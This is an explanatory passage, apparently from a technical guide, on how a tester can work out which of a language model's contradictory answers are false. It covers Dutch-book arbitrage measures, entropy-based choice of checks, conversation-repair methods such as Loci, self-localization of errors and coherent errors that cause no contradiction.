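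A tester can measure how often the model is right on each type of question instead of relying on its stated confidence. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asked 350 questions along with logically related versions, such as double negations. GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but its answers were consistent across all versions for only 86.6% of them. It therefore got about four original questions wrong and contradicted itself on about 47. Even if all four wrong answers were among those 47, the original answer was correct in the other 43. When GPT-5.4 contradicts itself on questions like these, the tester should first suspect its answers to the reworded versions. These rates come from questions with known answers, so they are a guide to other questions only if the model makes similar mistakes on them.

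## When the contradictory answers are probabilities

So far, each answer about the bridge has been a yes or a no, sometimes with a confidence attached. A model can also give a probability as its answer, as when it forecasts an election. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.5 to A, that the bridge opened before 1900, and 0.6 to D, that it opened in 1900 or later. The two probabilities add up to 1.1 instead of 1.

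The probability that the available evidence supports is a better standard than the opening date. The date alone would not show which probability is wrong, because 0.5 allows for either outcome. Suppose the model's incomplete records of the bridge support a probability of t for A, and so 1 − t for D. The total of 1.1 is compatible with different values of t. If t is 0.5, the model is right about A and 0.1 too high on D. If t is 0.4, it is right about D and 0.1 too high on A. If t is 0.45, it is 0.05 too high on both.

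### Why inconsistent probabilities guarantee a loss

Suppose a bookmaker uses the model's probabilities as prices for tickets that pay $1 if a statement is true. A trader sells the bookmaker a ticket on A for 50 cents and a ticket on D for 60 cents, collecting $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the trader pays $1 and keeps 10 cents, no matter when the bridge opened or which ticket is overpriced. If the prices had added up to less than $1, the trader would have bought both tickets instead. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

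Bruno de Finetti proved that a trader can guarantee a profit if and only if the probabilities are inconsistent, meaning that no way of spreading probability over the possible situations produces all of them. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using this theorem to test language models. A bet of size b on an event with price p gains b(1 − p) if the event happens and loses bp if it does not, and a negative b is a bet against the event. A program finds the bets with the largest guaranteed profit, with their total size limited to 1. For A and D, the best bets have size −$0.50 each and guarantee a profit of 5 cents. The largest guaranteed profit is zero only when the whole set of probabilities is consistent, so this test detects every contradiction that any other test of the same answers could find.

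### The arbitrage measure

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the guaranteed profit into a measure of how inconsistent a set of forecasts is. In their version, prices move as the trader bets. A trader who moves the price of a statement from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) if the statement is true and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it is false. The measure, V, is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. For a statement with probability a and its negation with probability b,

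V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, this profit is −2 ln(√0.2 + √0.3), or about 0.010. The trader earns it by moving the price of A to 0.45 and the price of D to 0.55. If A is true, the trader loses 0.107 on A and gains 0.117 on D. If D is true, the trader gains 0.096 on A and loses 0.086 on D.

V is more sensitive to gaps near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but their V is 0.057, more than five times as high. The disagreement is sharp because the first answer implies a probability of 0.11 for the negation, eleven times the 0.01 that the model gave.

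The trader's new prices, 0.45 and 0.55, also repair the contradiction, since they add up to 1. However, the repair changes both forecasts without showing which one was wrong. The model's 0.6 for D implies 0.4 for A, and the repair takes the midpoint between 0.4 and 0.5 in log-odds. If the records support 0.5, the repair has replaced a correct answer about A with a wrong one. A tester with a reason to trust the answer about A could give it more weight. With three times the weight, the repaired probability of A would be about 0.475. As with the penalties in weighted MaxSAT, the reason for the weights has to come from outside the contradiction.

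A common way to score a forecast is to take the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. V is the amount by which the repair raises the combined score of the two forecasts, so the repaired pair is guaranteed to score 0.010 better than the original pair. But a single forecast can still get worse, as it does if A is true and the repair lowers its probability from 0.5 to 0.45.

### More consistent forecasts were not always more accurate

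Paleka and colleagues tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, on questions about events after the models' training data ended. They used ten checks, including negation, paraphrase and several rules for conditional probabilities. Violations were common even with the tolerance set at V = 0.01, about the level of the 0.5 and 0.6 example. o1-mini exceeded that tolerance on 58% of the negation pairs built from prediction-market questions.

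They then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that did not as 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. One conditional check requires the probability of P times the probability of Q given P to equal the probability of both. Inconsistency on this check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on market questions and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 on market questions and −0.36 on news questions.

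These correlations are across forecasters, so they suggest that some checks can help a tester choose between two models, but they do not show which of a model's forecasts to distrust. The correlations may also arise just because better models do better at both tasks, as the researchers acknowledge.

The researchers also built ArbitrageForecaster, which queries a model on a question and some related ones, repairs the probabilities to make them more consistent, and returns the repaired answer to the original question. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results after four rounds of repair on news questions. The total-probability check compares a direct forecast of P with one calculated from the probability of Q and the probabilities of P if Q is true and if Q is false.

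| Check used for the repair | V on that check | Average V on all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.030 → 0.046 | 0.185 → 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.030 → 0.026 | 0.185 → 0.175 |
| Total probability | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.030 → 0.017 | 0.185 → 0.173 |

Repairing negation made the forecasts less accurate and less consistent overall. This could happen if GPT-4o-mini forecast negated questions less accurately than the originals, because the repair would then mix a worse forecast into a better one. The other two repairs improved the Brier score slightly. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the method did not reliably improve accuracy.

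### Two routes to the same probability

A more direct test needs questions whose correct probabilities are known. Suppose the model, given the records of the bridge, puts the probability of A at 0.6. The tester then asks for the parts of a calculation. The model gives 0.7 to Ada Lind having designed the bridge, 0.2 to A if she did and 0.8 to A if she did not. By the law of total probability, A should then have a probability of

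0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38.

The computed value is 0.22 lower than the direct answer.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models in this way. In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. The model sees each source's past accuracy, but not whether the source is careful or careless. The correct probability that a newspaper called the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so its overall chance of closing is 0.307. Potash asked each question in a separate conversation so that the model could not adjust one answer to fit another. Some items stated every number, while others used phrases such as "most sources are careful".

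Potash measured gaps and errors in log-odds. Let a be the direct answer, c the computed value and t the correct probability, all in log-odds. Then

a − c = (a − t) + (t − c),

and because the size of a sum is never larger than the sum of the sizes,

|a − c| ≤ |a − t| + |c − t|.

The gap therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two errors. For the bridge, the gap is 0.89, so at least one of the two values is off by about 0.45 or more. The inequality stays the same if a and c are swapped, so it gives no reason to prefer either value.

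Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer. The rank correlation ranged from 0.40 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol. When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was 0.1 or less. Part of this relationship follows from the inequality, as Potash notes. Still, the result is more useful for an audit than a correlation across forecasters, because an auditor can use it to rank a single model's answers by how much they need checking.

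### Which route to trust

Potash also recorded which value was closer to the truth when the gap was above 0.5 in log-odds, which is about 12 percentage points near even odds. The errors in the table are averages, also in log-odds.

| Model | Cases | Error of direct answer | Error of computed value | Computed value closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 1.68 | 1.25 | 64% |
| Grok 4.7 | 20 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 50% |
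| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16 | 0.75 | 1.09 | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 0.89 | 1.41 | 28% |

The other two models had few such cases, with two for GPT-6.1 Sol and four for Claude Opus 5.5. When the two values contradict each other, the tester should suspect the direct answer first for Gemini 3.8 Flash and the computed value first for Claude Haiku 5.5. For Grok 4.7 and GLM 5.3, knowing the model does not help the tester decide which value is closer.

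A tester could learn such a rule from cases with known answers and apply it to others, but the gain in these data is small. Choosing the better route for each model picks the closer value in about 72 of the 119 cases, compared with 65 for always trusting the direct answer. The 72 probably overstates how well the rule would do on new cases, because the rule was chosen using these same cases. If the two routes were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as Gemini's about 23% of the time, and one at least as uneven as Haiku's about 2% of the time. These percentages assume that the cases are independent, but some came from the same item.

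The more accurate value can still be badly wrong. Gemini's computed values had an average error of 1.25 in log-odds, which is the difference between 50% and 78%. A tester without labelled cases could instead take the midpoint of the two values in log-odds, as the arbitrage repair does for a statement and its negation. The midpoint's error is never larger than the average of the two errors, so it is a reasonable choice for a model such as GLM 5.3, where neither route is more accurate.

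If the computed value is wrong, the tester still has to find out which of its parts is wrong. In the bridge example, the parts are the probability that Lind designed the bridge and the two conditional probabilities. In DeepSeek's strongly inconsistent cases, the average error was 1.06 for unconditional probabilities and 0.63 for conditional ones. The correct answer is also less clear-cut in items that use words instead of numbers. Potash calculated it from numbers hidden from the model, so a model could be marked wrong for interpreting "usually" differently.

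Sometimes we can tell from a wrong answer how the model probably reached it. One item described 300 batteries from two production lines and asked how likely a battery would be to keep most of its capacity if technicians charged it slowly, whichever line it came from. DeepSeek answered 0.6735. To four decimal places, this is the success rate among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, most of which came from the line that did better with slow charging. DeepSeek's other answers gave the correct value, 0.605, which allows for the difference between the lines. The match strongly suggests that the model answered a different question, about only the batteries that had been charged slowly.

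### A larger test with two decision models

*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) provides better evidence for a model-specific rule, covering 2,500 labelled examples. Joy tested Jev, a commercial model, and Laya, an open one, both of which return probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text. Each model classified a question or request directly, for example as "pay bill". It also gave probabilities for broad categories, such as banking, and for the specific labels within each category. Multiplying a category's probability by a label's probability within that category gave a computed probability for the label. The table shows how often the most probable label was correct.

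| Test | Jev, direct | Jev, computed | Laya, direct | Laya, computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (factual questions) | 72.2% | 60.4% | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| CLINC150 (user requests) | 91.0% | 68.1% | 23.1% | 44.4% |
| MASSIVE (voice-assistant requests) | 83.3% | 66.9% | 23.8% | 33.0% |

On all three tests, the direct route was better for Jev and the computed route was better for Laya. A tester who used any one test to find the better route for either model would have chosen the better route on the other two.

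How well such a rule works depends on how good the model is. On CLINC150, Jev's two routes gave different labels for 307 of the 1,000 requests. The direct label was correct for 250 of these, the computed label for 21, and neither for 36. Laya's routes differed on 877 requests. The computed label was correct for 337, the direct label for 124, and neither for 416. Trusting the better route therefore gives the right label in 81% of Jev's disagreements but only 38% of Laya's.

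The route that chooses better labels may also give less reliable probabilities. On MASSIVE, the computed route raised Laya's accuracy by 9.2 percentage points, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.046 to 0.124. A tester who needs probabilities as well as labels should therefore check both.

One of Joy's examples shows how the choice of categories can cause a contradiction. Asked directly about a request for help with an electricity bill, Jev gave "pay bill" a probability of 1. Asked for the broad category, it favoured "utility" and gave "banking" a probability of zero. In the dataset, "pay bill" belongs to banking, so its computed probability was also zero. The broad answer is wrong by the dataset's definitions, but an electricity bill is a utility bill in everyday language, so the tester could just as well blame the category names.

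### Rewording noise and persistent inconsistency

A gap between two routes may also be an accident of wording. To separate chance variation from lasting disagreement, Potash asked some questions in three ways, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". The gap for item i in wording k is treated as

rᵢₖ = μᵢ + eᵢₖ,

where μᵢ is the part that persists across wordings and eᵢₖ is noise with variance σ². Averaging three wordings reduces the variance of the noise to σ²/3. Potash squares the average gap for each item, takes the mean over all items and subtracts σ²/3. The square root of the result is the typical size of the persistent gap.

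GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, and similar noise, 0.53 and 0.50. But GLM's persistent gap was only 0.11, with a 95% interval that included zero, while Gemini's was 0.28, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.40. Averaging GLM's answers over several wordings would probably remove much of the contradiction, and the tester may not need to choose a route. With Gemini, a substantial gap would remain. The results on which route to trust used only one wording, so some of those contradictions may have been noise that a second wording would have removed.

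A fixed correction would not remove the persistent gaps either. Claude Haiku's direct answers were 0.14 higher than its computed values on average, and Gemini's were 0.11 lower, but most of the inconsistency varied from item to item. When one wording led a model to reason for longer than another, the gap was not reliably smaller or larger.

### Locating a bias without an answer key

Contradictions can sometimes show which type of question a model answers badly, even when they do not identify a false answer. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For every label, they asked Jev for the probability that it applied and the probability that it did not. Whichever label is correct, the three probabilities that a label applies must add up to 1, so they must average one third, and the three probabilities that a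 label does not apply must average two thirds.

Jev's answers averaged 0.380 for the plain questions and 0.674 for the negated ones. A statement and its negation therefore added up to 1.054 on average, and 0.047 of the 0.054 excess came from the plain questions. Checking the pairs alone would have shown the excess but not its source. The third label made it possible to locate the source because it fixed what the averages had to be, 1/3 for the plain questions and 2/3 for the negated ones.

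The source of the bias can depend on how the tester obtains the probabilities. Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. When they read its probabilities from the first word it was about to produce, the probabilities were too low for both plain and negated questions, with the larger error, 0.169, on the negated ones. When they asked the model to write its probabilities down, those for plain questions were almost right and those for negated questions were 0.046 too high.

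A bias found this way is an average, so it may not apply to a particular pair of answers or to another subject. Jev's probabilities for plain questions were too high by similar amounts on the two kinds of material tested, 0.045 for pairs of sentences and 0.050 for medical abstracts. Its probabilities for negated questions were 0.029 too high for the sentences but 0.029 too low for the abstracts, so a correction based on either one would have doubled the average error on the other.

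## Asking further questions to separate the suspects

Given the model's confidence, the most likely explanation of the bridge contradictions is that C and D are false, but this has only a 40% chance of being exactly right. Further calculation with the same four answers cannot raise that figure, so the tester needs new evidence, such as a document that settles one of the answers, and has to decide what to look up first.

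A check is useful if the diagnoses predict different results for it. {C, D} predicts that C is false, while {A} and {B, D} predict that it is true. Looking up who designed the bridge will therefore exclude at least one diagnosis, whereas looking up the colour of the railings would exclude none.

### Choosing the most informative check

De Kleer and Williams choose the measurement that will leave the least uncertainty on average. They measure uncertainty by *entropy*,

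H = −∑ pᵢ log pᵢ, adding over the possible explanations,

where pᵢ is the probability of explanation i. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and the result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The seven possible sets of false answers about the bridge have an entropy of 2.30 bits.

Suppose the tester can check any of the four answers reliably. Each of the seven sets then predicts the result with certainty, and the expected fall in entropy equals the entropy of the result itself. For an answer with error probability q, this is

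−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

It is largest, at 1 bit, when q is 50%, and zero when the tester already knows the result.

| Answer checked | Error probability | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | 0.85 bits |
| B | 38% | 0.96 bits |
| C | 58% | 0.98 bits |
| D | 73% | 0.85 bits |

If a tester has time for only one check and wants to catch a false answer, D is the best choice because it is the most likely to be false. But if the tester wants to find out which of the four answers are false, C is the best one to check first. The tester already expects D to be false, and confirming it would still leave open whether B, C or both are false too. Checking A gives the same information as checking D, because exactly one of them is true.

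The best second check depends on the result of the first.

- **C is false (58%).** This explains the conflict between A, B and C, so the error probability of B falls to 20%, where it stood before the contradictions. D is now 86% likely to be false and A 14%. The tester should check B next, which yields 0.72 bits, compared with 0.59 for A or D.
- **C is true (42%).** Either B and D are false (55%), only A is false (36%), or A and B are false (9%). The tester should check A or D next, for 0.99 bits. If A is true, B and D must both be false and the search is over. If A is false, D is true and B has a 20% chance of being false.

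This ranking assumes that all checks take the same effort, as de Kleer and Williams do. The gap between B and C is only 0.02 bits, so if a birth record is easier to find than proof of who designed a bridge, the tester should start with B. The method also looks only one step ahead, because comparing whole sequences of measurements would take too much computation.

An explanation does not always predict the result of a check. Suppose the tester can find out only whether the bridge opened before 1880. If A is false, the bridge did not open before then, but if A is true, it may or may not have. When this happens, De Kleer and Williams treat the possible results as equally likely and subtract the uncertainty this adds from the entropy of the result. Here the entropy is 0.945 bits, but 0.725 bits of that come from not knowing the exact date, so the check is expected to give only 0.22 bits of information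 about which answers are false. A loosely related question is therefore a poor substitute for a direct check.

If a chain of four inverters gives a wrong final output and all four are equally likely to be faulty, the best place to measure is the middle. If the first inverter is two and a half times as likely to fail as each of the others, the best place is just after it.

### When to stop checking

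In their original paper, de Kleer and Williams suggest stopping when one explanation reaches a probability of about 90%, or higher if a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences. Their worked example shows that this rule can make the engineer stop too early. In the circuit with three multipliers and two adders, they suppose that multiplier 2 produces 2 too little and adder 2 adds 2 too much, so the two faults cancel out in the second sum. The engineer measures 10 for the first sum, 12 for the second and 6 for the product of multiplier 1. After these measurements, the probability that only adder 1 is faulty is 94%, even though adder 1 works correctly.

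An engineer who stopped at 90% would replace a working adder. Measuring the other two products raises the probability of the correct diagnosis, that exactly multiplier 2 and adder 2 are faulty, to 97%. De Kleer and Williams chose an unusual pair of faults to make the example difficult. Language models may produce such pairs more often than circuits do, because one false belief can affect several answers.

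### Locating misunderstandings in a conversation

An assistant that misreads a customer faces a similar problem. Suppose a customer asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records "before 6 p.m." Every flight it proposes will be wrong. When the customer rejects one, the assistant learns that something is wrong but not which record caused the error. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes Loci, a program that estimates the probability that each record is wrong and uses these estimates to decide what to check.

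Loci starts from a list of everything the customer might want, here all the available flights, and removes the rejected one. It gives each remaining flight x a probability b(x) of being the one the customer wants. The score of record i is the total probability of the flights that the record rules out:

cᵢ = ∑ b(x)[1 − ℓᵢ(x)], adding over the flights,

where ℓᵢ(x) is 1 if flight x fits record i and 0 if it does not. A record therefore gets a high score if it excludes flights that the customer may well want.

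To calculate b(x), Loci multiplies the flight's initial probability by a factor for each record. The factor is ρ if the flight fits the record and (1 − ρ)q if it does not. Here ρ is the assumed reliability of the records, and q reflects how likely a misreading was to produce that particular record. Loci then rescales the results to add up to 1. A flight that contradicts two records counts towards the scores of both, so the scores can add up to more than 1. Their sum is the expected number of wrong records.

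The calculation is simpler if exactly one record is wrong, all flights are equally likely at first, and all records are equally reliable. Let Nᵢ be the number of flights that conflict with record i but fit all the others. The probability that record i is wrong is then Nᵢ divided by the sum of these counts. Suppose six flights conflict with only the departure-time record, two with only the price record, and two with only the stopover record. The departure-time record then has a 60% chance of being wrong.

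Loci next checks the record with the highest score. If the score is below a lower threshold, Loci keeps all the records and resumes the conversation. If the score is above an upper threshold, Loci removes the record without asking the user. If the score is between the two thresholds, Loci asks the user to confirm the record. It repeats this with the remaining records until it resumes the conversation.

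### How well Loci works

Morosini and colleagues first tested Loci on a game of Twenty Questions, in which an assistant tries to identify a hidden animal, food, object or place. They introduced errors by replacing some of the assistant's records with ones that excluded the right answer. Across the failed games, they counted how often the record a method ranked first was wrong. "Counting" in the table is the rule for a single error.

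| Method | Exactly one error | 10% error rate | 30% error rate | 50% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loci | 71.9% | 50.9% | 58.6% | 74.4% |
| Counting | 73.7% | 50.0% | 56.4% | 62.8% |
| Random choice | 29.6% | 25.6% | 39.2% | 54.9% |

Loci has a clear advantage only when there are many errors. At the 50% error rate, the average failed game had 2.7 wrong records out of 5.2, so even a random choice was right more than half the time. With a single error, simple counting did slightly better than Loci. Loci was also given the true error rate. When Morosini and colleagues had it assume that records were 90% reliable while the error rate was 50%, its success fell from 74.4% to 64.3%. Under that assumption, each extra record that contradicts a candidate makes that candidate nine times less likely, so Loci underrates the right answer when several records exclude it.

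In a second experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, played both the assistant and the user, and made its own mistakes. After a failure, Loci needed an average of 8.1 further turns to reach the right answer, which was 46% to 79% fewer than the best competing method, depending on the category. Loci saved some of these turns by removing suspicious records without checking them, which the competing methods that ranked records never did. When Loci had to check every suspicious record, it still needed 35% to 50% fewer turns than the best competing method.

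Removing records is sometimes a mistake. On the larger task of identifying one of 200 bird species, always removing the top suspect took 217 turns on average, while always checking it took 22. In dialogues about hotels, restaurants and attractions, always removing was the most efficient policy, probably because the assistant could recover the lost information with one direct question.

### From misread requirements to contradictory answers

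The score applies to the bridge with little change. The seven combinations of true and false answers replace the flights, and the model's confidence in each answer replaces ρ. With q set to 1, Loci's scores are the error probabilities in the table above. Some games in the first experiment also ended in a contradiction, when the assistant's records left no possible answer.

The counting rule is much less suitable. It would identify A as false with certainty because A is the only answer that could be false by itself, yet A is the least suspect of the four once the tester considers confidence. Morosini and colleagues' results also support this, since counting did comparatively poorly when there were several errors.

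A tester has the same choice between keeping, checking and removing. If D is not important, the tester can withdraw it without checking it and spend the time on C. However, Loci always checks the most suspect record, which may not be the most informative one. When the user rejects a record in the game, Loci removes it but does not revise the other scores, because in a yes-or-no game this would reveal the correct record. A tester can use such a result. If D is false, A must be true, and that helps with B and C.

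The largest difference is that the check on a record was always right in the experiments. That is plausible because users usually know what they want, but nobody has the same authority over the history of a bridge. Loci also needs a list of possibilities that includes the truth. A tester can list seven combinations, but 20 yes-or-no answers have more than a million combinations before the constraints exclude any.

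### Choosing a source for the check

An unreliable check gives much less information than a reliable one. If a check on C gives the wrong result 10% of the time, its expected information drops from 0.98 to 0.52 bits, and at 20% it drops to 0.27 bits. Even these figures assume the source's mistakes are independent of the model's.

A document or a calculation is usually the best source. A program can work out whether someone born in 1905 could have designed a bridge before 1900, but only a record can show when Lind was born. The tester should look for a record made at the time, because a later website may repeat the mistake the model learned.

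A person is most useful when the contradiction may come from the questions. Someone who knows the local history might point out that there were two women named Ada Lind, which no check on A, B, C or D alone would reveal. But an expert who answers factual questions from memory can also be wrong, and expert time is expensive.

Another model is cheaper, but like the LLM judges it may share the first model's mistakes, so its agreement is weaker evidence than its accuracy suggests.

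Asking the same model new questions takes even less effort, and the tester can choose them based on what earlier answers showed, which a question set fixed in advance doesn't allow. Suppose the answers to three new questions each point the right way about C 80% of the time. The majority is right about 90% of the time if their errors are independent, but is no more reliable than a single answer if all three come from the same false belief.

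Showing the model its contradictory answers and asking which one is false takes the least effort of any option, but this check is also the most likely to repeat the original mistake.

### Asking the model to find its own mistake

Morosini and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model the questions and answers from its failed games, along with the possibilities each record allowed, and asked it to rank the records by how likely they were to be wrong. Recovery took 21.2 turns with the model's ranking and 12.5 with Loci's, although both methods checked every suspect the same way. Checking the records in random order took 21.9 turns in the main experiment, so the model's ranking seems to have been little better than chance. The researchers suggest that the misunderstanding that caused the error also affected the diagnosis. They did not test whether a stronger model would do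 better.

Models are better at finding mistakes in their reasoning when they write it in separate steps. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on problems in mathematics, science and common sense. When a model's final answer was wrong, they told it so and asked it to find the first faulty step. They then deleted that step and everything after it, and had the model continue from there.

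When the models wrote their reasoning one step at a time, 60% to 80% of the cuts removed the first error, compared with 30% to 45% for ordinary continuous reasoning. Continuing from error-free text led to the right answer two to four times as often as continuing from text that still contained the error.

Cutting too early also counted as a success, so these percentages don't measure how often the models located the first error exactly. Three other models supplied the reference location of the first error, but all three chose the same step in only 51% of cases. When they disagreed, the researchers used the earliest step any of them had chosen.

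The results were much worse when the models also had to judge whether their answers were wrong. A single self-check caught 68% of the wrong answers but also flagged 33% of the correct ones. After several rounds of correction, the models had made 10.9% of the initially correct answers wrong and fixed only 6.2% of the initially wrong ones. Requiring nine self-checks to agree before changing an answer lowered these figures to 6.0% and 3.5%.

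A contradiction can supply part of the missing information, because a tester who finds one can truthfully tell the model that at least one answer is false, without knowing which. But in Samanta and colleagues' first experiment, the models were also told whether each new answer was correct. A consistency check can show only whether the contradiction has gone, and changing a true answer could also remove it. Errors in reasoning may also be easier to spot than errors of fact. A model can find a slip in arithmetic by rereading the calculation, but rereading "Ada Lind was born in 1905" does not show whether the date is right.

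When a model judged its answer wrong but could not find a faulty step, Samanta and colleagues went back to its original answer, because keeping the latest one in these cases had made 51% of the initially correct answers wrong. A tester could likewise ignore a model's claim that it made a mistake if the model cannot identify the mistake.

Locating errors can help in training even when it is imperfect. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, had models find the first faulty step in failed solutions and try several new continuations from that point. Across ten benchmarks, this worked better than restarting from a random step, which suggests that the models located errors better than chance. However, the training used problems with known answers, so it could reward the correct continuations.

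### How software testers narrow down a fault

In metamorphic testing, a violated relation does not show which output is wrong. But the tester's aim is to find the faulty code, and that is sometimes possible without identifying the wrong output.

A common method, *spectrum-based fault localization*, records which statements of a program run in each test. Statements that run in many failed tests and few successful ones are the most suspicious. But this requires knowing which tests failed, as Xie, Wong and colleagues note in *Spectrum-based fault localization without test oracles*. *Metamorphic slice* (Xie, Wong and colleagues, 2013) avoids this requirement by treating each group of related runs as a single test. The group fails if its outputs violate the relation expected between them, and a statement counts as used if it ran in any of the group's runs.

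Suppose a tester compares ten pairs of runs and four violate the relation. One statement ran in all four violating pairs and in only one of the other six, while another ran in all ten. The first statement is the better suspect, even though the tester cannot tell which output was wrong in any of the four pairs.

*Failure proximity*, a related method, groups failures that are likely to have the same cause. *Code Coverage-Based Failure Proximity without Test Oracles* adapts it to violated relations and tests it on 50 program versions, each with two deliberate faults. The groupings were statistically comparable to those of the usual method, which requires knowing which outputs are wrong.

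*Impacts of test suite's class imbalance on spectrum-based fault localization techniques* found that locating faults this way becomes less effective as the ratio of satisfied to violated groups rises. Adding many tests that the program passes easily may therefore make the fault harder to find.

A language model has no short list of statements to inspect, but a tester can record what each question requires, such as understanding a negation, comparing dates or knowing the year the bridge opened. If most contradictions involve negated questions and few consistent groups do, negation is the likely cause. The tester then has reason to suspect the answer to the negated question in a new contradiction, but no proof that it is false.

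Software testers also choose further tests by expected information. *Spectrum-Based Sequential Diagnosis*, by Gonzalez-Sanchez, Abreu and colleagues, describes SEQUOIA, which repeatedly picks the test that should narrow down the possible faults the most. Calculating the entropy over every combination of faults would take too long, so SEQUOIA estimates it from a subset. It also allows for faults that appear in only some runs, which de Kleer and Williams excluded. A language model that gives different answers to the same question has a similar kind of fault, so one correct answer on a repeat does not show that the original answer was correct.

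## False answers that cause no contradiction

Every method so far starts from a contradiction, so none of them can find a false answer that agrees with all the others. Such an answer is a *coherent error*. It usually comes from something the model has learned wrongly and applies to every related question, whereas a random error may well disappear when the tester asks again.

When an audit finds no contradictions, the tester may have asked the wrong questions. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent across all versions of a question only 60.3% of the time. Passive-voice rewrites caused little trouble, but the model did 26.3 percentage points worse on the hardest logical rewrite. For o4-mini, the same gap was 1.7 points. A tester who used only passive-voice rewrites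 would have missed many of GPT-5.4-mini's contradictions.

### A false date that passes every check

Suppose the bridge opened in 1935, but the model has learned that it opened in 1890. It answers yes to four questions:

- Did the bridge open before 1900?
- Was it already open when Ada Lind was born in 1905?
- Was it open in 1914?
- By 2000, had it been open for more than 100 years?

All four answers are false, but they would all be true of a bridge that opened in 1890, so they don't contradict each other. Asking more questions of this kind doesn't help, because the model works out each answer from the same date.

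Suppose the tester also asks whether the bridge was still under construction in 1934. The model answers yes, perhaps because it learned this from a different text. This answer is true, but it contradicts each of the other four. Either the fifth answer is false or the other four all are. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being false, the first explanation is 19³, or about 6,900, times as probable as the second. The tester would therefore reject the only true answer with great confidence.

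As with the repeated wordings of D, the calculation treats answers from one source as if they were independent. If all four answers depend on a date that has a 5% chance of being wrong, the two explanations are equally likely. Before concluding that an answer is false because it contradicts many others, a tester should therefore consider how many separate sources the others are likely to have.

### How often models repeat a wrong answer

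The easiest coherent errors to count are wrong answers that a model repeats when asked the same question again. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked several open models the questions in MMLU-Redux, a four-option test of general knowledge, ten times each. They counted an answer as consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times. The table shows the results at a temperature of 0.3, a setting that allows little randomness. For inconsistent answers, "right" means the correct option was the most frequent choice or tied for most frequent.

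| Model | Consistent, right | Consistent, wrong | Inconsistent, right | Inconsistent, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 58% | 22% | 7% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 41% | 33% | 8% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80% | 18% | 1% | 1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-instruct | 70% | 29% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-instruct | 81% | 15% | 2% | 2% |

Llama-3.3-70B was wrong on about 19% of the questions and repeated nearly all of those errors, so asking again would have exposed very few of them. Raising the temperature to 1.0 helped only a little. The model still repeated the same wrong answer on 16% of the questions and was inconsistently wrong on 4%. Some of these repetitions may not reflect a false belief, because a model that tends to pick a particular letter when unsure would also repeat itself.

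Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, used questions without answer options, so a preference for a letter could not affect the results. They counted a model's most likely answer as a self-consistent error if it was wrong and 15 randomly sampled answers all had the same meaning. They tested nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

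Tan and colleagues also tested whether existing methods could detect these errors. One method, semantic entropy, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. It ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one 82% to 92% of the time when the errors were inconsistent, but only 36% to 54% when they were self-consistent. Guessing would score 50%. Scores can fall below that because the researchers had selected errors that did not vary, whereas models sometimes vary their wording or answer even when they are right.

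Classifiers that read the model's internal activity did better on self-consistent errors when trained on labelled answers from the same dataset, reaching 75% to 86%. Adding a classifier that read a second model's activity raised this to between 81% and 93%. A second model helps because its false beliefs are often different. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This looks more encouraging than the evidence that LLM judges tend to share mistakes, but judges choose between two or three verdicts, while an open question has many possible wrong answers.

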